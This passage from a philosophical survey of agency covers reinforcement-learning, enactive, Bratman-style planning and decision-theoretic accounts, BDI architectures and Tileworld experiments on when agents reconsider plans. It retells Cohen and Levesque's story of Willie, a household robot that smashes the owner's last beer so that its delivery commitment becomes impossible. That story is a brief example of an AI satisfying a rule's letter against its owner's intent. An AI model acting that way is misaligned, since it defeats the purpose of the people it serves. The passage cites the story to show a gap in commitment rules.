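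The planner is a harder case than the maze robot, whose programmer made all the choices. R-Max does the same kind of calculation as the planner once it has filled in its tables, so the only difference is where the tables came from. A chess program that starts with only the rules may also find moves that its programmer would never have thought of. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of agents is an ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways. By that standard the planner seems to be an agent, but a Q-learner seems not to be, because it stores values and has no model of outcomes. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead are capable of something we can reasonably call acting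 for reasons.

Butlin prefers to start with actions, which he defines by their causes. An output is an action if the system produces it because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A reinforcement learner that starts by choosing at random therefore becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. It remains an agent if engineers stop training it once it performs well enough and freeze its policy, as they often do, although some causal accounts of agency imply the opposite. Defining agents by their capacity to learn would instead count an untrained system as an agent and exclude a frozen one.

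It seems to follow that an agent does not need a loop when it acts. Suppose someone freezes the learner in the example, puts it in s₁ once, and switches it off as soon as it chooses to wait. Its choice still came from the right kind of learning, so on Butlin's view it was an action. His account is a version of the history claim, since the loop must have shaped the system but need not still be running. By the same test, he denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents.

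### Identical behaviour with different histories

Engineers can also copy an agent by supervised learning, using records of what it does in each state as labels. In the example, the labels would be "wait" for s₁ and "collect" for s₂. A network trained on these labels will behave just as the original does, but Butlin says it is not an agent.

One objection is that two systems with identical behaviour should have the same status. If the original and the copy were both frozen with exactly the same weights, they would respond to every input in the same way, through the same internal steps, and no examination could tell them apart. If only one of them were an agent, being an agent would make no difference to anything it did from then on.

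Butlin replies that agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions. The original learned to wait because waiting led to more reward, while the copy learned to wait because that was the label. The value of waiting helps to explain why the label was there, but the copy's learning process was not sensitive to that value. If s₂ began to give a reward of only 0.5 during training, the original's estimate for waiting would fall towards 0.45 and it would switch to grabbing. The copy would keep learning to wait until someone changed the labels.

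Butlin supports the reply with an analogy from biology. On a mainstream theory of biological function, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. This history sets a standard that a heart can fail to meet. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A gas hose may go on leaking because its fumes poison anyone who tries to repair it, but leaking is not its function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that natural selection and learning from feedback both produce genuine functions. AlexNet has features with functions in this sense. Goals belong to whole systems, and Butlin thinks they arise only when a system learns from information about how its outputs lead to later inputs and rewards, so the copy has functions but no goals.

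The analogy shows that a property can depend on history even when nothing in the present reveals it, but not that agency is such a property. The difficulty is clearest with "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first, because it has learned nothing. But it would step out of the way of a falling branch just as a person would, and anyone who thinks this is plainly an action has a reason to reject his account.

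Butlin also argues that theories based only on present causes do not easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN. Neither system does much reasoning before a particular output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is a problem for anyone who wants to count DQN as an agent and exclude AlexNet, though not for someone who would exclude both. History is clearly relevant to why a frozen system waits, but it doesn't help predict what the system will do next if one already knows its weights.

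### The enactive account

Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that treats perception and thought as part of an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde applied it to agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). They object that most definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, use words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They propose three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal agency.

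*Individuality* means that the system itself must create its boundary with its environment. A pen, a lamp and a desk form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are physically joined, but Barandiaran and his colleagues think it usually counts as one system because its designer or an observer treats it that way. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it builds and repairs its own membrane.

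*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It need not supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird acts even though the wind carries it. Nor do statistics about cause and effect always settle the matter. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips fall in almost the same way, but only the diver has acted. The solution Barandiaran and colleagues propose is that an agent modulates the conditions of the interaction:

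dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

Here S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both. Q is the set of conditions that govern the interaction, and p stands for some of these conditions. In the last equation, the system's own state changes p during a period T. For example, a diver's muscles end contact with solid ground and begin a free fall, and gravity causes the rest of the motion. The system has to make such changes systematically and repeatedly, but not constantly. So one brief act can be an action if it belongs to a system that keeps interacting with its environment.

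*Normativity* means that the system must regulate its interactions according to its own norms or goals, which it can meet or fail to meet. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they do not serve any norm that the person's organisation generates.

Their verdicts on five cases show how each condition can fail:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
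| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this view, whether something is an agent depends on the particular interaction. A kitten is not the agent of its own warming, but it may be the agent when it crawls towards milk.

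### Why the loop must help to sustain the system

The enactive argument connects goals to survival. An agent can fail at what it is doing, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the laws of physics. Failure requires a standard, and if an observer or designer supplies it, the success or failure is really theirs. A living cell has a standard of its own because it is precarious. Its membrane holds in the chemical reactions that build the membrane, and neither would last without the other. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell, whatever anyone thinks.

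On this account, a system acts when it regulates its interactions in response to such conditions. A bacterium swims towards sugar by changing how it rotates its flagella, the filaments that propel it. The sugar feeds the reactions that maintain the bacterium, including its ability to swim. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a self-sustaining network of interdependent processes that adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. If the loop made no difference to whether the system kept going, they would have no basis for saying that the system had anything at stake in it.

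A thermostat senses and acts in a loop, but it has no stake in the result. Someone else chose the temperature, and the thermostat's existence doesn't depend on keeping the room warm, since it would still be a thermostat after years unused on a shelf.

The same reasoning excludes many systems that Butlin accepts. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside. DQN can lose every game without any threat to its existence. Butlin sets their approach aside as more focused on biology. The two accounts also differ on which period of a system's existence matters. Swampman would be an agent from the start on the enactive definition, because its body already maintains itself, whereas a frozen game-playing policy would not be one, however it had learned.

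An agent's own goals may not have to come from self-maintenance, since people smoke and some starve themselves for a political cause. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that belong to other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits or social identities, so a cigarette might help maintain the habit of smoking even as it harms the smoker. Their definition can then account for such cases, but it becomes harder to say what a given action is supposed to maintain. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) also objects that the enactive conditions are hard to apply in practice beyond the simplest agents and environments. Barandiaran and colleagues partly concede this, saying that whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as an ordinary variable is often up to the modeller.

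### What a machine would need

An artificial agent of this kind would have to produce and maintain its own organisation, and act to protect it. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, trace these design principles to earlier work by Froese and Ziemke, and report that machines that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does not clearly qualify. It acts to keep itself running, but its parts do not regenerate one another, and an empty battery does not destroy it.

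Some researchers therefore try to build robots with self-sustaining patterns of behaviour in place of a metabolism. They reason that a habit can resemble a living thing, because it lasts only if the robot keeps doing it, and doing it makes the robot more likely to do it again. Such a habit could provide norms, since some movements would help preserve it and others would break it up. Kiverstein and colleagues hope to model this with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes organisms as acting to remain in the states they expect to be in. But they acknowledge that the framework also fits swinging pendulums, and that critics say its mathematics assumes a symmetrical interaction between system and environment. If the critics are right, the framework cannot capture the asymmetry that the second enactive condition requires.

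Other researchers have loosened the conditions when applying them to AI. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes normativity as behaviour guided by specific goals, without requiring that the system generate them. A thermostat could meet that condition. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which concerns an autonomous agent on a public blockchain, addresses normativity only as an economic precondition. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) stays closer to the original conditions. It calls an artifact precarious if the artifact regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity, those conditions can fail, and changes in them affect its later behaviour. The docking vacuum cleaner comes much nearer to meeting this version, because it loses capacity when it loses charge.

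### Whether agency requires life

A common worry about the enactive account is that it ties agency too closely to life. Its clearest example of an agent is a bacterium, and the condition that excludes most machines is modelled on metabolism. The definition might therefore exclude those machines simply because it describes living things.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, replies that none of the three conditions refers to life. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits as well as chemical reactions. Tomczyk tests the conditions on groups and "extended" systems, such as a person working closely with a computer. She argues that the person and the computer together can meet all three conditions, although the combined system is not itself alive.

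Her examples do not fully answer the worry, because each contains a living part. She acknowledges that the human supplies the intention and motivation, and that the living components ensure the whole system meets the conditions. She leaves purely artificial systems for separate treatment, but suggests that an artificial autonomous system would be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism without being biologically alive. On this reading, agency requires an organisation very much like that of a living thing, but not biology itself. Barandiaran (2025) keeps that emphasis in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, tracing agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy.

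Tomczyk also discusses a problem with boundaries that Fred Cummins raised. The kitten is not the agent of its own warming because its mother moves it. But if an observer treats the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and the family seems to be an agent. This threatens the individuality condition, which was supposed to make the boundary independent of observers. The formal definition offers a partial defence because it requires each part of the network to support another, and the mother would probably survive without the kitten. Like many enactivists, Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw the boundaries differently depending on what they are studying.

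### Rafiee and Sutton's proposal

Researchers in reinforcement learning have begun to take up the enactive account. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that AI should adopt four enactive ideas: learning from continual experience, treating perception as inseparable from action, autonomy, and embodiment. They also argue that reinforcement learning falls well short, which is notable because Sutton co-wrote a leading textbook on it.

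On autonomy, Rafiee and Sutton separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the standards it uses are its own. A classifier that learns from labels can't evaluate its own behaviour and has no standards of its own. A control system can measure how far it is from a target at each moment, but someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of behaviour by its results, the ability Butlin emphasises, but it still depends on a reward function from outside. Methods that reward a system for improving its own predictions reduce this dependence, but Rafiee and Sutton think full autonomy in the enactive sense has not been achieved.

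On the enactive view, a standard's origin matters less than its present connection to the system. Animals did not choose their standards either, since evolution gave them hunger and pain. But hunger usually tracks something the animal needs to stay alive, whereas an Atari score has no such connection to DQN. An engineer could create one by making a robot's reward depend on the robot's condition, so a standard that comes from outside the system need not rule out artificial agents.

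It is less clear which condition the reward should track. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in a machine means preserving its battery charge, its hardware or its learned competence, but leave the question open. If preserving battery charge were enough, the docking vacuum cleaner would be a plausible candidate for agency. A program with no body might qualify if preserving learned competence were enough, since it could practise skills that it would otherwise lose.

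## Bratman's practical reasoning and the architectures built on it

The philosopher Michael Bratman studies how people decide in advance what they will do, and how those decisions then shape their thinking. His theory of practical reasoning requires neither learning nor self-maintenance. In the late 1980s, he and several computer scientists turned the theory into designs for artificial agents. Those designs run in a loop of sensing and acting, but it isn't obvious that the theory needs one.

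### Intentions as commitments

For Bratman, practical reasoning means weighing options in light of what a person wants and believes. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that an intention is a separate state of mind, with functions that a desire lacks. Many philosophers had thought that wants and beliefs could explain intentions. On their view, someone who raises an arm intending to hail a cab simply wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will bring one. Bratman argued that this leaves out planning. People often settle on a future action in advance, and sometimes they settle on one of several options that look equally good to them.

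A desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with other desires, but an intention to play settles the matter, so there is normally no need to keep weighing the pros and cons. Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. As Bratman points out, someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because no workable plan could include both.

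In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman uses a trip home to show how intentions guide later reasoning. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention raises the problem of how to get from the hotel to the airport, which makes some options relevant. Together with his other plans, it also rules some of those options out. An afternoon limo would get him there, but he has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only after narrowing the options to these two. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally look for one when he sees that it is six.

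Intentions also resist reconsideration, although some new beliefs oblige a person to think again, most clearly the belief that the intended action has become impossible. Others, such as an extra reason to do what one already intends, normally call for no rethinking. Harder cases fall in between. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hears on the way about a string quartet playing nearby. Either discovery is a possible reason to reconsider, but Bratman thinks it can be reasonable to watch the play anyway.

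### Why limited agents plan

Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. His first answer is that deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when they have to act. Deciding early lets people think carefully about actions they will later have to take quickly. His second answer is that intentions help people coordinate. Someone who knows they will be on the Sunday flight can arrange the rest of the weekend around it, and their spouse can plan to meet them at the airport.

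Plans are usually partial because people's knowledge is limited. A person can decide to buy a book and leave the route to the shop and the choice of credit card for later. Working out those details a week ahead would often be a waste, because a road may close or a card may expire. The person fills them in as the time approaches.

Reconsidering a plan has disadvantages too, because it takes time people could spend on other useful things and may force them to undo arrangements that depended on the plan. The theatregoer might correctly conclude that the string quartet was the better choice, and still lose out overall by arriving late and missing a friend. Bratman therefore holds that it can be reasonable to act on an intention even if one would have abandoned it on reflection. People can't stop to calculate whether each reconsideration would be worthwhile, since that would require more deliberation.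 They rely on habits instead, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run.

All this applies to planning agents, and Bratman does not think every agent is one. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he writes that people are purposive agents but adult humans are "more than that". They also reflect on their motives, form plans and policies, and see themselves as persisting through long projects. A purposive agent pursues goals, while a planning agent also makes commitments about the future that organise what it thinks about and does. A cat stalking a bird seems purposive even if it never decides today what it will do tomorrow.

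### The 1988 architecture

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). They thought two research traditions had each solved half of the problem. AI planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a given goal, but were usually designed on the assumption that the world would not change during the search. Decision theory explained how to choose between options but took the options as given.

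The design has four stores of information. Two hold the agent's beliefs and desires. A third, the plan library, holds recipes, which are beliefs about which actions would produce which effects in which conditions. The fourth holds the plans that the agent has actually adopted, made up of intentions. Reasoning then proceeds in five steps:

1. The means-end reasoner takes a partial plan and proposes ways to complete it. For a plan to read a certain book, it might propose going to the library or to the bookshop. It can wait, but it has to run before the plan becomes too incomplete to carry out.
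2. The opportunity analyser proposes options that no existing plan calls for, in response to changes that the agent perceives. These include chances to satisfy a desire and chances to avoid a threat.
3. The compatibility filter checks each proposed option against the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
4. The filter override checks the same options at the same time, looking for signs of an important problem or opportunity. If an incompatible option sets it off, that option also goes on to deliberation, along with the intention it conflicts with.
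5. Deliberation weighs the options that remain and produces new intentions, which join the agent's plans.

The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. A filter this crude will sometimes let through an incompatible option or block a compatible one, but these errors may be acceptable for the computation it saves.

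They illustrate the override with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a dead screen with a replacement picture tube, having assumed that the old tube has burnt out. They call the robot cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it does not. Neither is always right:

| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Result of deliberating, or what it would have been | Did the policy pay? |
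|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turn up the contrast, which is far cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair it, which is slightly better | No, deliberating cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Yes | Replace it as planned | No |
| A spare tube that is worse than Rosie's | No | Use Rosie's tube as planned | Yes |
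| A spare tube that is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | No | Switch to the spare | No |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | No | Switch to the spare | Yes |

In the last case the robot uses the worse tube, but Bratman and colleagues do not count this against its design. A designer also could not build an override that always got these cases right. If a quick test could identify exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the robot could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option whenever the test came out positive. The designer can only choose which mistakes to risk. It makes sense for Rosie to reconsider often if picture tubes are very expensive, and to carry on if the available tubes are nearly identical.

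### The belief-desire-intention cycle

Programs that represent beliefs, desires and intentions separately are called belief-desire-intention systems. Georgeff and Ingrand describe one, the Procedural Reasoning System, in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (1989). They applied it to malfunctions in the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation. Most planning programs at the time worked out an entire course of action before starting. Georgeff and Ingrand objected that an agent often can't learn how best to finish a task until it has done the first part.

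Their system stays committed to its plans nonetheless. Once it has decided to reach a goal through three subgoals, it normally stops looking for other ways to reach that goal, even if circumstances change and a better one appears. This is safe only if the reasons for choosing a plan usually turn out to be correct. New facts and goals can still interrupt the system, so an alarm can turn it to a more urgent problem.

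Payne (2013), in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of lecture slides, builds up a general version of the cycle in seven stages. The last stage works roughly like this:

```
 1  beliefs, intentions := starting values
 2  repeat forever:
 3      percept := reading from the sensors            [SENSING]
 4      beliefs := beliefs updated with percept
 5      options := things worth pursuing, given beliefs and intentions
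 6      intentions := choice among options
 7      plan := steps that should achieve intentions
 8      while plan has steps left, and intentions are
        neither achieved nor impossible:
 9          carry out the next step                    [ACTING]
10          percept := reading from the sensors        [SENSING]
11          beliefs := beliefs updated with percept
12          if a quick test favours reconsidering:
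13              repeat lines 5 and 6
14          if plan no longer fits beliefs and intentions:
15              repeat line 7
```

The agent senses once before it chooses what to do and again after every step it takes. Line 10 closes the loop, because by then the agent's own action may have changed what it senses.

Suppose a delivery robot has a parcel for a desk at the far end of an office. At line 6 it chooses to deliver the parcel by three o'clock, and at line 7 it plans to go down the east corridor. After it sets off, its sensors detect a shut door across the corridor at line 10. The robot stays in the inner loop because the delivery is still possible by the west corridor, which also leads to the desk. The quick test at line 12 might check only whether the robot can still arrive on time. It is ten to three and the west corridor takes six minutes, so the robot keeps its intention. Its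 plan no longer works, so it makes a new one at line 15.

If the robot then receives a message that the recipient has gone home, the test at line 12 should lead it to reconsider. It can then give up the delivery and go to recharge. If the shut door had blocked the only route, the intention would have become impossible to achieve, so the inner loop would have ended and the robot would have gone back to line 3 to choose something else.

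Payne's early versions lack lines 10 to 15. They sense once, make a plan and carry out all of it before sensing again, so the robot would drive into the door. Sensing and replanning while it carries out the plan lets the robot change its route. Adding line 12 lets it reconsider whether to make the delivery, without having to do so after every step.

Specifying exactly when a robot should give up an intention is difficult. Payne quotes a story by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque about Willie, a household robot that must keep its commitments until it has fulfilled them or they become impossible to fulfill. Its owner asks for the last beer, and Willie fetches the bottle, smashes it and leaves. Delivering the beer is now impossible, so Willie has followed its rule. Line 8 has the same gap, since it ends the pursuit of an impossible intention without checking who made it impossible.

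### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing such designs. A robot moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear over time, so a plan may become pointless before the robot finishes it, or a better hole may appear nearby.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare policies for when a robot should reconsider its plan. A cautious robot reconsidered at every time step, a bold one only after finishing its current plan, and others at fixed intervals in between. They varied how fast the world changed and measured how effectively each robot collected points.

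The bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious robots could do better in a fast-changing world because they detected when a target had disappeared or a new opportunity had appeared. Payne adds that this advantage can shrink when planning takes a long time, since a cautious robot does more of it.

Georgeff later used a graph from this work in Georgeff, Pell and colleagues' *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, the record of a panel discussion. He describes the bold robot there as replanning only at crucial times, unlike conventional software, which sticks to a plan forever. He reports that conventional software does better than constant replanning when the world changes slowly, but soon does worse as change speeds up. A system therefore does not always benefit from giving more attention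 to the new information it has.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel, stockpile tiles and match their shapes to the holes. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change. The least committed robot stopped to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. She ran 51 trials of each of the 154 combinations. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, with one tick being the time the robot takes to move one unit of distance. She measured effectiveness by the robot's score, adjusted to a common scale.

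The most committed robot did better on average at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. A t statistic compares the difference between two averages with the variation among trials, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference. The t statistic was 1.1 at the slowest rate (1 on Pollack's scale), 7.0 at a rate of 20, and 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because the robot could sometimes complete every task, while both robots failed at nearly everything in the fastest world.

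The advantage also grew and then shrank as the pace of change increased. Pollack explains that faster change brings more options and leaves less time to consider them, so ignoring some helps more, but the robot also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. Beyond a certain point, making a robot more committed no longer improved its results.

Both studies found that commitment can help, but their results differ for fast-changing worlds. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious robots did best under some conditions, whereas Pollack's least committed robot never did. This may be because Pollack used the filter from the 1988 design, which screens out options that conflict with a plan unless they seem important enough, while Kinny and Georgeff's robots reconsidered on a schedule. The time needed for planning may also have differed.

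The experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent needs a loop, because they measured only how well the robots performed, and every robot, even the boldest, looked at the grid again before choosing its next hole.

### When to reconsider

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a recent paper, argues that researchers still lack a good general rule for when to reopen a decision. A schedule is too crude, because whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed. (He also objects to the word "bold" for a robot that never reconsiders and prefers "stubborn".)

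Pollack and Ringuette used a rule based on points. Their robot reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than its current target by at least a set margin. Deliberation can then use a better estimate:

value of a hole = score ÷ (distance from robot to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles needed)

Suppose the robot is heading for a hole worth 12 points, four steps away, and the one tile it needs is two steps from the hole. The estimate is 12 ÷ (4 + 2 × 2) = 1.5. A hole worth 20 points then appears ten steps away, with its tile five steps from it, for an estimate of 20 ÷ (10 + 2 × 5) = 1. The new hole is worth 8 points more, so if the margin is 5 points, the robot stops to deliberate and keeps its original target, which has the higher estimate. If the margin is 10, it carries on and saves the time it would have spent deliberating.

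Cariani objects that this rule is too closely tied to Tileworld and may fail even there. If a robot needs just three more points to reach a target total, it might do best to fill a small hole right beside it, but a rule based on higher scores would make it pass over that hole. Comparing how desirable the options are overall would solve this problem, but the test would then take almost as much computation as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid.

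Another approach treats reconsideration as reasoning about whether to reason. Cariani describes a Tileworld model by Martijn Schut and colleagues in which the robot divides its average distance from all squares by the number of new holes since it last deliberated, then compares the result with its distance to its chosen hole. If the chosen hole is four steps away, the average distance is ten and there are two new holes, the robot compares 4 with 5 and carries on. With five new holes, it compares 4 with 2 and deliberates. Cariani doubts that these numbers are good estimates of the value of deliberation, since they leave out how many points the holes are worth. He also sees little reason to call such a simple test reasoning about reasoning.

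He himself proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when a conflicting option has a high enough value in at least one respect that takes almost no computation to check. A delivery robot, for example, might reconsider when it notices that a new parcel is marked urgent. It would work out whether switching parcels is better overall only after deciding to deliberate. The test takes little computation and applies to many tasks, but as stated it would miss an option that is fairly good in every respect and outstanding in none.

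All such rules matter less where faster computers let an agent compare every option almost instantly, because the agent then doesn't need a separate filter. Cariani accepts this but thinks that many ordinary plans, such as choosing when to change the subject in a conversation, are too open-ended for this kind of comparison.

The best rule for a machine may also differ from the best rule for a person. Bratman discusses a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes some sickness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no longer any reason to drink. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that one should be the kind of person who drinks it anyway, because only such a person can get the money. Bratman disagrees, because he thinks a reflective person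 should reconsider a plan when abandoning it would obviously be better, unless they have a reason to distrust their own judgment. But he suggests that a designer could reasonably build a machine that sticks to its plan in such a case, since the designer cares only about how well the machine does in the long run.

### Whether planning needs a loop

A single-pass system runs lines 3 to 7 of the cycle once and stops. It might take in a map of the office and a list of parcels, choose one parcel to deliver and return a route. On Bratman's theory, it is debatable whether the system has formed an intention to deliver that parcel.

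There is a good case that the system has formed an intention. It weighs several options and settles on one, which gives it the problem of finding a route. It can then ignore the other parcels and any route that conflicts with what it has already decided. Setting problems and ruling out options are two of the main things that intentions do in Bratman's theory, and both can happen before anything moves. Some intentions also concern only the present, such as Bratman's example of an intention to start a car now, which leaves hardly any time for second thoughts.

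The argument against counting a printed route to the desk as an intention is that an intention must also last and control what the agent does. Bratman and colleagues distinguish the recipes in an agent's plan library from the plans it has adopted. The route looks more like a recipe, because the program that printed it will not follow it, keep to it when a more attractive parcel appears, or give it up if the door is shut.

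A defender of the single-pass system could reply that intentions involve only a disposition to persist, which may never be exercised, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A person who decides to post a letter and walks straight to the postbox has an intention even if nothing happens on the way to test it. But that person would have responded if the road had been closed, whereas a program that has already stopped can't respond to anything. So the theory seems to require the ability to take in new information, even if no relevant information ever comes.

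The information that leads an agent to reconsider a plan need not come from the senses. A route planner might settle on crossing a certain bridge, start working out the roads beyond it and find that they lead nowhere useful. It then has to decide whether to look harder for a way through or reconsider the bridge. Its commitment saved it from comparing every bridge at every stage, and the new information came from its own calculations. The toxin puzzle involves no surprise either, since the person knows at midnight exactly what the afternoon will be like. Persisting with an intention therefore requires reasoning that takes time, but not necessarily further sensing. Whether a neural network can do anything similar within one forward pass is an empirical question.

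A new observation also does not always complete a sensing-acting loop, since a robot may reconsider because of news it did nothing to cause, such as a recipient going home. Another feature of intentions on Payne's list more clearly requires a loop. Agents keep track of whether they have succeeded and tend to try again if they fail, and to do this a system usually has to sense the effects of its own actions. Bratman's example of intentional action, playing a video game, includes this kind of feedback. The player watches the target while steering a missile towards it, and stops trying when they see the missile hit. But Bratman uses the example to make a different point about intention, and does not claim that every intentional action needs such feedback.

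Even if planning agency needs a loop, it doesn't follow that agency in general needs one. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) makes his claim about "us", whose intentional activity almost always belongs to some longer plan. His category of purposive agents allows for agents that do not plan. John Pollock argues in *Planning Agents* that the ability to make and carry out plans is the essence of a *rational* agent, but he defines agents in general as entities that act upon the world.

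Computer scientists can also find it useful to program with beliefs, desires and intentions without accepting Bratman's account of them. In the panel discussion that Georgeff and colleagues recorded, Martha Pollack distinguishes belief-desire-intention models in general from Bratman's more specific claim that rational agents concentrate on their existing intentions and tend to bypass options that conflict with them.

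*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, draws on reinforcement learning to challenge Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The Q-learner that waits for a larger reward shows why one might doubt these claims. Its estimate of the value of waiting already includes the later reward, so it does not first choose the reward as its end and then look for a means. Bratman could reply that such a learner is a purposive agent but not a planning one. That would protect his account of planning, but it would also grant that a system can pursue goals without having intentions in his sense.

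Bratman argues that agents need intentions mainly because thinking takes time, a reason that would not apply to an agent whose thinking took no time. Tenenbaum describes the older view that a rational agent chooses, on each occasion, the action that best satisfies its desires given its beliefs. Bratman and colleagues allow that this may be a plausible model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which could work out the best action at every moment. Such an agent might still make commitments so that others could rely on it, but it would have little use for them if it were alone and had only one choice to make. Bratman's theory gives no reason to deny that it would be an agent when it made that choice.

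## Views on which a single decision can be enough

An agent with unlimited computing power and only one choice to make is an unusual case in Bratman's theory but the basic case in decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. The calculation uses only what the decision-maker knows beforehand, so it doesn't require a second choice or information about how the first one turned out.

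*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a minimal decision task with one decision, the observations available when the decision-maker chooses, and one utility. The best policy has the highest expected utility.

### A machine that decides once

Suppose a machine controls the floodgate of a dam. It reads the rainfall and the river level once, then spends several hours simulating thousands of storms to decide whether to open the gate. Its simulations give a 30% chance that the river will flood a town if the gate stays shut, a harm of 100. Opening the gate will certainly flood some fields, a harm of 20. The expected harm of leaving the gate shut is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the machine opens it. Its operators then switch the machine off for good.

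There is a good case that the machine has acted, since it compared what each option would lead to and opened the gate because of the answer. If an engineer had made the same calculation, opened the gate and died that night, few people would doubt that the engineer had acted.

Most definitions that require a loop, including that of Guo and colleagues, exclude the floodgate machine. A defender of the loop could require only that a system be able to complete one. The vacuum cleaner that someone unplugs after its first suck would meet this requirement. So would the floodgate machine, because it would have sensed the water falling if its operators had left it on.

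But suppose the machine's sensor burns out while taking the first reading, so that the machine could never have sensed anything twice. It still deliberates and chooses exactly as a machine with a sturdier sensor does. It would be strange if the quality of the sensor determined whether a machine had acted.

The defender might reply that the example only seems convincing because we imagine a person in the machine's place, and that the machine is just doing a long calculation from an input to an output, as a compiler does. But the machine opens the gate because of what the water would do, while a compiler produces a certain file because it matches the source code, whatever happens when someone runs the file.

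Decision theory supports the view that an agent can decide just once, but it doesn't show that any particular single-pass system is an agent. It covers how a decision-maker should choose, not which systems are decision-makers. In Richens and Everitt's model, for example, an image classifier also faces a decision task, in which the label is the decision and a larger penalty for a wrong label means a lower utility.

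The number of decisions also depends on how one describes the task. Richens and Everitt point out that a process with many steps can be modelled as a single choice of policy, whose utility is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The two-square vacuum cleaner has four possible percepts and four commands, so there are 4⁴ = 256 rules that use only the latest percept. A programmer can pick the best of them without a loop, and that one decision settles how the vacuum cleaner will respond to every percept, although the vacuum cleaner still needs a loop to carry out the rule.

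### The intentional stance

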